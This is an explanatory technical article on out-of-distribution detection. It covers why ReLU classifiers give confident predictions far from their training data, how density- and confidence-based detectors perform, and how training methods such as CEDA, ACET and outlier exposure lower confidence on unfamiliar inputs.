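# Confident predictions far from the training data in neural networks

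## Confidence, likelihood and the idea of detecting new inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. The task arises because a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that are fitted to a set of examples during training, returns an output for any input of the right size. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will also label a chest X-ray as a cat or a dog. Researchers also call the task anomaly detection, novelty detection or open-set recognition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes differences in set-up between these fields but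 finds that researchers use the names interchangeably.

The scores usually used to detect new inputs are a classifier's confidence and the input's likelihood under a model of the inputs. Two papers from 2018 found problems with both. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied classifiers on inputs scaled away from the data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested image models on inputs including pictures of house numbers.

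### From logits to confidence

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores for an input, called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that class k receives

p(k) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)].

Suppose a fruit classifier gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 to apple, pear and plum. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. Multiplying every logit by three keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.95, because the exponential function grows so quickly.

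Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The scores −8, −9 and −10, which one might read as a poor fit with all three fruits, again give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Even for a photograph of a bicycle, the least confident output possible is one third for each fruit. With K classes, confidence can't fall below 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when all the logits are equal. Ordinary training doesn't push the logits towards equality on inputs that the training set doesn't contain.

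The problem is older than deep learning. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) described a neural network that monitored the pointing motors of a large antenna for tracking spacecraft. The network divided all its probability among normal operation and three common faults, leaving none for any other state. Such an antenna can fail in thousands of other ways. Each is very unlikely, but one of them will probably occur over time, and a classifier of this type has no built-in way to detect it.

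### Likelihood, density and probability

A classifier models the probability of a class given the input, while a generative model describes how the inputs themselves are distributed. The generative models relevant here assign each input x a density p(x), or an estimate of it, called the likelihood of x under the model. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training examples.

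The probability of a region is found by integrating (adding up) the density over it, so the size of the region matters as much as the height of the density. For example, if a quantity has a density of 5 on an interval of length 0.01 and 0.5 on a neighbouring interval of length 1.9, the short interval has ten times the density but holds only 5% of the probability, with the other 95% in the long one. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one, and its value changes with the units of measurement.

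For images, researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D,

where D is the number of input values. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so D is 3,072. Lower bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood. Pixel values are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255, and on that scale a model that spread its density evenly over all possible images would score 8. The division by D hides how large the differences are. One bit per dimension, on an image of this size, is a factor of 2 to the power 3,072 in density, a number with 925 digits. Since pixel values are whole numbers and a density is a continuous function, Nalisnick and colleagues add a little random noise to the images in training, which brings the density closer to a probability for each small cell around an image.

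Three families of generative model recur in this research:

- A normalizing flow maps each input invertibly to simple noise and computes an exact likelihood from the density of that noise and the amount by which the map stretches or squeezes space.
- A variational autoencoder describes each input through a smaller set of hidden variables and gives an estimate of the likelihood, normally a lower bound.
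- An autoregressive model predicts each input value from the values before it and multiplies the predictions together, which also gives an exact likelihood.

### Datasets and measures

Most of the experiments use one image dataset for training and another with the same image dimensions for testing. A few datasets appear repeatedly.

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
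- FashionMNIST: greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and the same number of images, but 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): colour images of 32 × 32 pixels showing digits cut from photographs of house numbers.
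- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces.

A novelty signal is any score used to judge whether an input is unlike the training data. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a signal because, if 99 inputs in 100 are familiar, a detector that labels everything familiar is right 99% of the time. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold loosens, this curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts as familiar against the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that it accepts. The area equals the chance that the score ranks a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more familiar.

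In use, a detector needs a threshold. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still accept many OOD inputs. When Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its confidence to pick out CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 0.86, but the detector accepted 72% of the CIFAR-100 images at the 95% threshold.

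### Rejecting inputs of low density

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop measured the novelty of each input, related it to the reliability of the network's output, and tested the procedure on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Bishop wanted to address companies' hesitation to use neural networks, which arose because nobody could demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine operation. Novel inputs were a likely source of errors.

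Later researchers took from this work the simple rule of fitting a density model to the training inputs and refusing to make a prediction for any input whose density falls below a threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the classifier probably had too few examples in such a region to make a reliable decision there. TU Delft's *One-class Classification* gives the example of a classifier of apples and pears that labels a stray object a pear, whereas a density threshold would reject the object.

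Smyth reached nearly the same rule through Bayes' theorem. He added an extra state, "unknown", to the antenna's list and computed

P(unknown | x) = p(x | unknown) P(unknown) / [p(x | unknown) P(unknown) + p(x | known) P(known)].

The term p(x | unknown), the density of data that nobody has seen yet, is hard to choose. Smyth called the choice "basically ill-posed" and in practice made the density flat over a bounded range of values. With a flat density c, the formula reduces to a threshold on p(x | known), and "unknown" is the more probable answer exactly when p(x | known) is less than c × P(unknown) / P(known). Anyone who sets a density threshold is therefore making an assumption about what new data look like, even if they don't state it.

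The method worked on the antenna. During one test, the system assigned about two minutes of data to the unknown state. This looked like a false alarm until Smyth inspected the recordings and found large disturbances of unknown origin. The network without a density model also detected a problem, but classified it as one of the known faults. But the density model used only two of the twelve available measurements, because density models of the time worked poorly with many inputs, such as the thousands in an image.

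### Images that people cannot recognise

By 2014 neural networks classified photographs well, and it became easy to test how they handled other images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. Their algorithm kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, altered one at random, and used the altered version to replace the stored image for any class where it scored higher. In one variant each pixel changed independently, which produced images like television static. In another, a small formula generated the whole picture, which produced regular patterns and repeated shapes.

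The search needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce unrecognisable images that a network trained on MNIST classified as every digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The network's error rate on real digits was 0.94%. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or above. The regular patterns reached a median of 88%, about the same as natural photographs. Many of these patterns had some trace of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but did not look like the object.

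Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training set under a new "fooling" class, retrained the network and ran the search again. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference on MNIST. On ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88% to 12%, perhaps because the generated patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

In their explanation, a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the area the training examples occupy. The classifier can therefore give high confidence to an image that is far from any boundary but also far from any example. They suggested that a density model might identify such images by their low p(x), but they couldn't test this because the generative models of 2014 didn't scale to images like those in ImageNet. Their experiment is also limited as evidence about ordinary new inputs,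 because an algorithm had searched for images that would raise the classifier's confidence.

### Rejecting inputs of low confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, studied new inputs that nobody had optimised. They proposed a simple detector that rejects an input when an ordinary classifier's confidence is low. The method, which became known as the softmax baseline, needs no second model and no change to training.

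The proposal only requires familiar inputs to receive higher confidence than new ones, and in the experiments they mostly did. The confidences were still poor estimates of the probability of being right. For example, a classifier of MNIST digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

| Trained on | New inputs | Mean confidence on new inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
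| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.88 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

The last two rows come from a network that labels the parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The detector did little better than guessing on weblogs, which are close to newspaper prose in style. In the CIFAR-100 rows, pure noise received a higher average confidence than real photographs of scenes, although the noise is surely less like the training images. So confidence here gives a rough ranking that is useful on many pairs of datasets, but it doesn't track how strange an input is.

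### Two senses of "far from the data"

Descriptions of these failures often place the troublesome inputs "far from the training data", and the phrase covers two different situations.

One meaning of "far from the training data" is distance in input space. An image is a list of D numbers, so it is a point in D-dimensional space. Multiplying all the numbers by a large enough factor, such as 10 or 1,000, moves the point as far from the data as we like, but the result soon stops being an image because pixel values have a fixed range. If that range is 0 to 1, two colour images of 32 × 32 pixels can be at most about 55 units apart (the square root of 3,072). Distances between measurements with no natural upper limit have no such bound.

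An input can also differ from the training data in content while its pixel values stay ordinary. A house number and a photograph of a truck both have pixel values within the permitted range, but they depict different things. The distance between two images' pixel values is a weak guide to such differences. Salehi and colleagues point out that some inputs deviate little from the rest in raw pixels but a great deal in the features that a network has learned. Conversely, moving a finely striped picture sideways by one pixel can change almost every pixel value without changing the content.

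Inputs scaled away from a ReLU classifier's training data are far from that data in distance. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images because it needs an unbounded input space. House numbers shown to an image model trained on CIFAR-10 differ from its training data in content, as do the unrecognisable images of Nguyen and colleagues.

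## ReLU classifiers on inputs scaled away from the data

In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, the hidden units, those between the input and the output, each compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. They output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In December 2018, Hein and colleagues proved that, under a weak condition on the network's weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's confidence as close to 100% as one likes. The result doesn't depend on the training data or the training method.

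### Linear regions

A function is affine if it multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network applies an affine function and then max(0, t) in every unit. For a given input, some units have positive sums and are on, while the others are off and output zero. All inputs that switch the same units on pass through the same chain of affine functions, which combine into a single one:

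f(z) = Vz + a.

The matrix V has one row for each class and one column for each input value. The logit of class k is v_k · z + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V, a_k is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

Inputs with the same pattern of on and off hidden units form a linear region. Each hidden unit adds one linear inequality (its sum is positive, or it isn't), which restricts the region to one side of a flat boundary. The region is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Some of them must extend to infinity, because together they cover an infinite space.

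Convolutional layers, average and max pooling, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also produce functions of this form. The "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, does too. The theorem therefore covers the image classifiers common at the time.

### Why the confidence tends to one

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray from the origin, which may cross from one linear region into another. The ray can't leave a region and return to it, because the region is convex and would have to contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses finitely many boundaries and stays in one region beyond some value of α.

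In that last region V and a no longer change, and the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

f_k(αx) − f_l(αx) = α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l).

Let k be the class with the largest value of v_k · x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, while the constants a_k and a_l stay the same. The softmax probability of class k is

p(k) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)])),

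where the sum runs over all the other classes l. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If the rows for classes k and l were identical, the gap between their logits would stay at a_k − a_l at any distance within the region, and the ratio of their probabilities would stay fixed. If these two classes had the largest logits, neither probability would approach 1. In the extreme case, every unit of the last hidden layer is off throughout an outer region, so V contains only zeros and the output is constant there. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. Identical rows in one region would also affect only the rays that eventually stay in that region.

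Even when all the rows differ, two classes can tie for the largest value of v_k · x if x lies on the flat surface where (v_k − v_l) · x = 0. This surface has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it has no volume, and a randomly chosen x has zero probability of falling on it. The theorem therefore covers "almost any" direction. Close to the surface, the confidence still tends to 1, but slowly, because the gap between the two classes' values grows at a small rate.

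### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier has a single input x, two classes with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and training examples that all lie between −1 and 1. It has two linear regions, which meet at zero. For positive x the logits are x and 0, so the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is 0.73 at x = 1, the edge of the training data, 0.95 at x = 3 and 0.99995 at x = 10. The classifier is therefore far more confident at x = 10 than on its training data, although it has no examples anywhere near 10. Scaling up any input raises the confidence in this way, except at x = 0, where it stays at 0.5.

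A common correction for overconfident classifiers is to divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 5 lowers the confidence at x = 10 from 0.99995 to 0.88, but the confidence is back to 0.99995 at x = 50, where the gap between the logits is 50/5 = 10. Dividing by a constant leaves the logits affine in each region, so the theorem still applies. Rejecting inputs with low confidence also fails, because the confidence passes any threshold below 1 as the input is scaled up.

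### Radial basis function networks

Not all classifiers have this problem. A radial basis function network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the N training examples x_1, …, x_N:

f_k(x) = Σ w_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the sum runs over the training examples l, the weights w_kl come from training, and γ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance. Far from all the examples every term is close to zero. The logits are then almost equal and each class gets a probability of about 1/K.

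Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes k and m, of Σ |w_kl − w_ml|. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, for example, the required distance is about 2.16. Beyond it, all ten probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11.

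Hein and colleagues described a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem, and concluded that only a change of architecture could solve it. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, made such a change. They trained a second network to estimate the probability q(x) that an input is in-distribution, and mixed the classifier's output with a uniform guess:

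p(k | x) = q(x) p_in(k | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

Here p_in is the output of an ordinary classifier, which may be as overconfident as before. The second network computes a score g(x) and turns it into q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). Meinke and colleagues forced all the weights in its last layer to be negative. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so the linear growth along a ray that makes the classifier overconfident can only lower g in this network. As g falls, q(x) tends to zero and the confidence tends to 1/K.

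### How far noise has to be scaled

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient factor α exists but doesn't give its size. Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest factor, starting from 1, at which a normally trained classifier reached 99.9% confidence on each of a set of uniform noise images, in which every pixel value is a random number between 0 and 1. They also clipped scaled noise back to between 0 and 1 and counted how often the confidence was still above 95%.

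| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Clipped images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The medians come from 10,000 trials. The factors are small enough to matter in practice for any input without a fixed range, because a sensor that reports in the wrong unit can easily be off by a factor of ten. Classifiers that Hein and colleagues had trained to be unsure on noise also reached 99.9% confidence, mostly at larger factors.

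Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled far along such a ray. A uniform noise image nearly always has a pixel value close to the maximum of 1, so almost any factor above 1 takes it out of range. The theorem describes the limit as the scaling factor goes to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee high confidence at any given finite factor.

The clipped images are valid, however, and nearly all of them still received high confidence. Distance is unlikely to be the reason, because a noise image with 3,072 values has a length of about 32 (the square root of a third of 3,072), and even a completely white one has a length of only 55. Clipping mainly changes what the image looks like. At a factor of 8.1, it sets about 88% of the values to exactly 1, which leaves a mostly white picture with scattered darker values. So high confidence on meaningless images also occurs inside the pixel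 range, but there it's an experimental finding about particular networks and doesn't follow from the theorem.

### When only one input grows

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, adapted the theorem to inputs in which one value is extreme and the rest are ordinary, as can happen in a table of medical measurements. When a single input value grows, the ray again ends in one linear region, and the growth of each logit depends only on that value's column in V. If V has no zeros and all the entries in the column differ, the probability of one class tends to 1. The requirement that the entries differ replaces the original theorem's requirement that no rows repeat. Ulmer and Cinà also proved that several uncertainty scores computed from a group of networks level off at fixed values as an input becomes more extreme.

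The condition can fail. On a synthetic dataset with two input values, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero somewhere in the matrix, all in one outer region. A zero can arise when the boundary between two classes runs parallel to one of the axes, because moving along the boundary doesn't change the prediction.

Time is an input that grows without limit in ordinary use. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, studied networks that predict the stage of the disease from a brain scan and its date. To apply the theorem, they separated the date, which grows, from the scan, which doesn't. The scan adds a fixed amount to each first-layer unit's sum, so one can treat it as part of the unit's constant. This leaves a smaller ReLU network whose only input is time, and its confidence tends to 1 as time increases.

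This argument needs a slightly stronger condition than Hoffmann and Klein state. They assume that the rows of the full matrix differ, but the rows of the smaller network's matrix must differ too. A network that ignored the date would have only zeros in that column, and its confidence would not change with the year. Ulmer and Cinà's requirement that the entries in the column differ rules this out.

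Hoffmann and Klein trained on 942 observations of 242 people from 2005 to 2008, classified as normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. They tested on people from the same study who returned years later. Their main measure was the expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated classifier and at most 1. For a ReLU network that received only the current scan and date, the error was 0.10 within the training period, 0.52 on 92 observations from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on 11 observations from 2023 to 2025. The network's F1 score, a measure of correct classification averaged over the three classes, fell from 49% to about 6%. By then the people were also at least eight years older and their brains had changed, so the later dates alone may not explain the whole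 decline.

They also ran a simulation with artificial scans, ten disease stages and a network that used each person's earlier scans and scores. The training period lasted 14 months, and the test dates extended about four and a half years before and after it. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%. The calibration error outside the training period was 0.64, or 0.39 when the last layer's weights had a distribution instead of fixed values.

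According to Hoffmann and Klein, the limiting behaviour appears within practical time spans, such as a few years beyond the observed data. In one of their plots, the network puts nearly all the probability for a simulated patient on a single stage. On average, though, confidence was well short of certainty. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so it was at most 0.78 in the simulation. For the patients of 2016 to 2022, an F1 score of 6% over three classes means that at most 18% of the predictions were right, so average confidence was at most 0.70. The networks were still badly overconfident within a decade or so.

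### Smooth units and normalisation layers

Many recent networks use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. The GELU has no straight pieces, so the argument about regions doesn't apply directly, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results carry over. Far from zero, though, it is almost identical to the ReLU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (*Exactness at Inference*, 2026) trained small GELU networks to reproduce x² from examples between −3 and 3. One network output about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, far below the correct 40,000 but still growing in a straight line on both sides. The outputs of 14 of the 15 networks they checked grew on both sides. In the other network, all the units responded to increasing x, and the output went flat on the left. These networks predicted a number instead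 of a class, but if logits grow in the same way at different rates, the softmax again drives the confidence to 1.

A normalisation layer changes a network's behaviour far from the data more than a smooth unit does. Layer normalisation takes the n outputs of a layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting vector has Euclidean length √n, however large the original outputs were. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually have such a layer just before the final affine step that computes the logits. With final weights w_k and constant b_k, the logit of class k is then bounded between b_k − ‖w_k‖√n and b_k + ‖w_k‖√n. The theorem does not apply to such a network, because the network is no longer piecewise affine.

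Bounded logits can still give high confidence. If the layers before the normalisation are ReLU layers, their outputs far along a ray have the form αu + c, where u and c are constant vectors. Normalising removes the factor α, so the result approaches the normalised u, unless all the entries of u are equal. The confidence therefore approaches a value that depends on the direction of the ray and need not be low. With n = 100 and two classes whose final weights differ by a vector of length 1, the logit gap can reach 10. This gives a confidence of 0.99995, the same as in the one-dimensional example at x = 10.

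A normalisation layer's effect also depends on its position. If a residual connection runs around the layer, large values can bypass it until a later normalisation layer rescales them. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, doesn't limit large values after training, because it subtracts and divides by constants saved from training. This is an affine step, so the theorem still applies to the network. A language model's input is also a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be scaled up. Ulmer and Cinà note that arguments about limits can't be used for such inputs.

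For any fixed weights, a normalisation layer bounds a network's output, but the bound can be huge if the weights are. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied how training affects this bound. They analysed fully connected networks in the limit of infinitely many units per layer, trained to predict a number with squared error. A single normalisation layer anywhere in such a network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, below a bound that depends on the architecture and the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. They also proved that weights with the lowest possible training error can produce arbitrarily large outputs even with a normalisation layer, so the result depends on the training process and not only on low training error.

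In experiments by Ziomek and colleagues on finite networks, adding a normalisation layer raised the share of variance explained from 0.31 to 0.50 on proteins larger than those in training. The networks with and without the layer performed almost equally on proteins of the sizes seen in training. Ziomek and colleagues don't regard the layer as a general solution, because a bounded prediction can be wrong, and on some problems the prediction should continue a trend.

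### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite pattern on many real shifts in the data. As inputs became less like the training set, the networks' outputs moved closer to a constant, which was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training set, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10, so confidence falls as the outputs approach it.

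Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The new data included blurred and noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. To measure how much a new dataset differed from the training data, they trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant guess. The evidence from reviews is weaker, because the researchers kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident on their mistakes anyway.

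Kang and colleagues also found that training leaves each layer's weights most sensitive to a few directions, and that the internal signals of familiar inputs mostly lie along them. The signals of unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. They saw similar patterns in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, so normalisation alone doesn't explain the drift towards that guess.

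Whether the drift is useful depends on what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues scored choices on CIFAR-10, giving 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Without using the image, a network can expect an average of −3.5 points for any label and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict the points for each choice drifted towards these values as they added noise to the images, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier drifted towards equal probabilities but kept choosing labels because it had no option to abstain.

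Both results can hold because they concern different changes to the input. In any linear region, the logits are Vx + a. Hein and colleagues keep the direction of x fixed and increase its length, so Vx eventually outweighs a. Kang and colleagues' experiments change the content of the inputs but keep their size ordinary. These inputs produce a smaller Vx, so a dominates. Their theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of limited length.

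The same network can be unsure about an unfamiliar input and confident about a scaled-up copy of it. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies the logits by α. Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by only 0.5 on an unfamiliar input, for a confidence of 0.62. Multiplying that input by 20 increases the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. Any nonzero gap, however small, leads to confidence close to 1 if the input is scaled up enough.

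Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently. They say that outputs grow without limit only in networks that predict numbers from a few inputs without normalisation, and that softmax probabilities can't grow this way. They are right about the probabilities, but classifiers still have the problem, because the failure Hein and colleagues describe is a probability close to 1 far from the training data.

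The drift towards a constant guess has known exceptions, even for inputs of ordinary size. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. The network's internal signals became larger than they were for the original digits, and its outputs moved away from the constant guess. Kang and colleagues also tested a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its outputs drifted towards the constant when they blurred the photographs, but moved away from it, towards higher ages, when they added speckled noise. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

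## Training a classifier to be unsure on noise

Alongside their theorem, Hein and colleagues proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising the classifier for confident predictions on them. The trained classifier is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies, and the method is meant only to lower confidence on meaningless images within the range of valid pixel values.

### Two training objectives

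Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a single example this is −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. The simpler of the two methods, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a second term:

(1/N) Σ −log p(y_i | x_i) + λ E[max_k log p(k | Z)].

The sum runs over the N training examples x_i with labels y_i. Z is a random noise image, and E is the average over such images. The expression inside the brackets is the logarithm of the confidence on Z. It is 0 at full confidence and falls to its minimum, log(1/K), when all K classes are equally probable. λ is the weight of the second term. Hein and colleagues set it to 1, so half of the images in each training step were noise.

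Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half had every pixel value drawn at random. All the images were then blurred, and their contrast was stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1. The blurring creates broad light and dark patches, which photographs also have.

CEDA only lowers confidence at the noise images that happen to come up in training, and a small change to one of them can raise the confidence again. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore applies the penalty to the most confidently classified point near each noise image:

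(1/N) Σ −log p(y_i | x_i) + λ E[max_u max_k log p(k | u)].

Here u ranges over all images in which every pixel value is within ε = 0.3 of its value in Z. Finding the worst u exactly is impractical, so Hein and colleagues take 40 small steps from Z, each in a direction that increases the confidence, and train the network on the point they reach. They test the finished classifiers with a stronger search of 200 steps.

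### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the average confidence of three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUROC when confidence serves as the novelty signal.

| Test images | Confidence, plain | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, plain | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Most confident point found near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
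| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.858 |

Test error was 8.87% for plain training and for CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET, so the extra term did not reduce accuracy. CEDA and ACET both lowered confidence on noise to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, but only ACET kept it low near the noise images.

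Confidence also fell on images of house numbers, which neither method had used in training, but not on photographs of new objects. The share of CIFAR-100 images accepted at the 95% threshold was 71.5% before and 71.1% after. The penalty only requires the network to tell noise from CIFAR-10 photographs. Any feature that separates the two is enough, such as sharp outlines, which photographs of unfamiliar objects also have.

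The training set therefore affects which images get low confidence. When Hein and colleagues trained on SVHN, ACET lowered the average confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.732 to 0.435, and on photographs of classrooms from 0.722 to 0.148. When they trained on MNIST, it lowered confidence from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothes, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. They found that confidence was harder to reduce when the new images were similar in structure to the training images.

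The improvement on house numbers may also depend on the type of noise. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a version of ACET that started from uniform noise. Its AUROC on the house numbers in SVHN was 0.828, well below the 0.958 of their ordinary classifier. Starting from real photographs instead raised the AUROC to 0.937, still slightly below that of the ordinary classifier.

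Networks trained with ACET still assign 99.9% confidence to noise that is scaled up far enough. The median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On MNIST it rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵. The largest logit must exceed each of the others by at least 6.9 for 99.9% confidence, so a factor this large means the MNIST logits barely change as the noise is scaled up. This is close to the theorem's exception, in which the output is constant.

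ACET helped more with scaled noise clipped back to valid pixel values. After plain training, networks assigned over 95% confidence to close to 100% of these inputs. With ACET, that share fell to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on SVHN.

### Real images instead of noise

At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a similar penalty with real data in place of noise. Their method, outlier exposure, adds the term

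λ E[−(1/K) Σ log p(k | x′)],

where x′ is an image from a large auxiliary dataset and the sum runs over the K classes. This term is also smallest when all the classes are equally probable. Unlike the CEDA term, it grows without limit if any class probability approaches zero.

For the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. They trained existing classifiers for a few more passes through the data with the extra term, then tested them on several datasets not used as outliers. The false alarms in the table are the familiar images that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. The false positive rate at 95% reverses the roles of familiar and OOD images.

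| Trained on | AUROC, plain | AUROC, with exposure | False alarms, plain | False alarms, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

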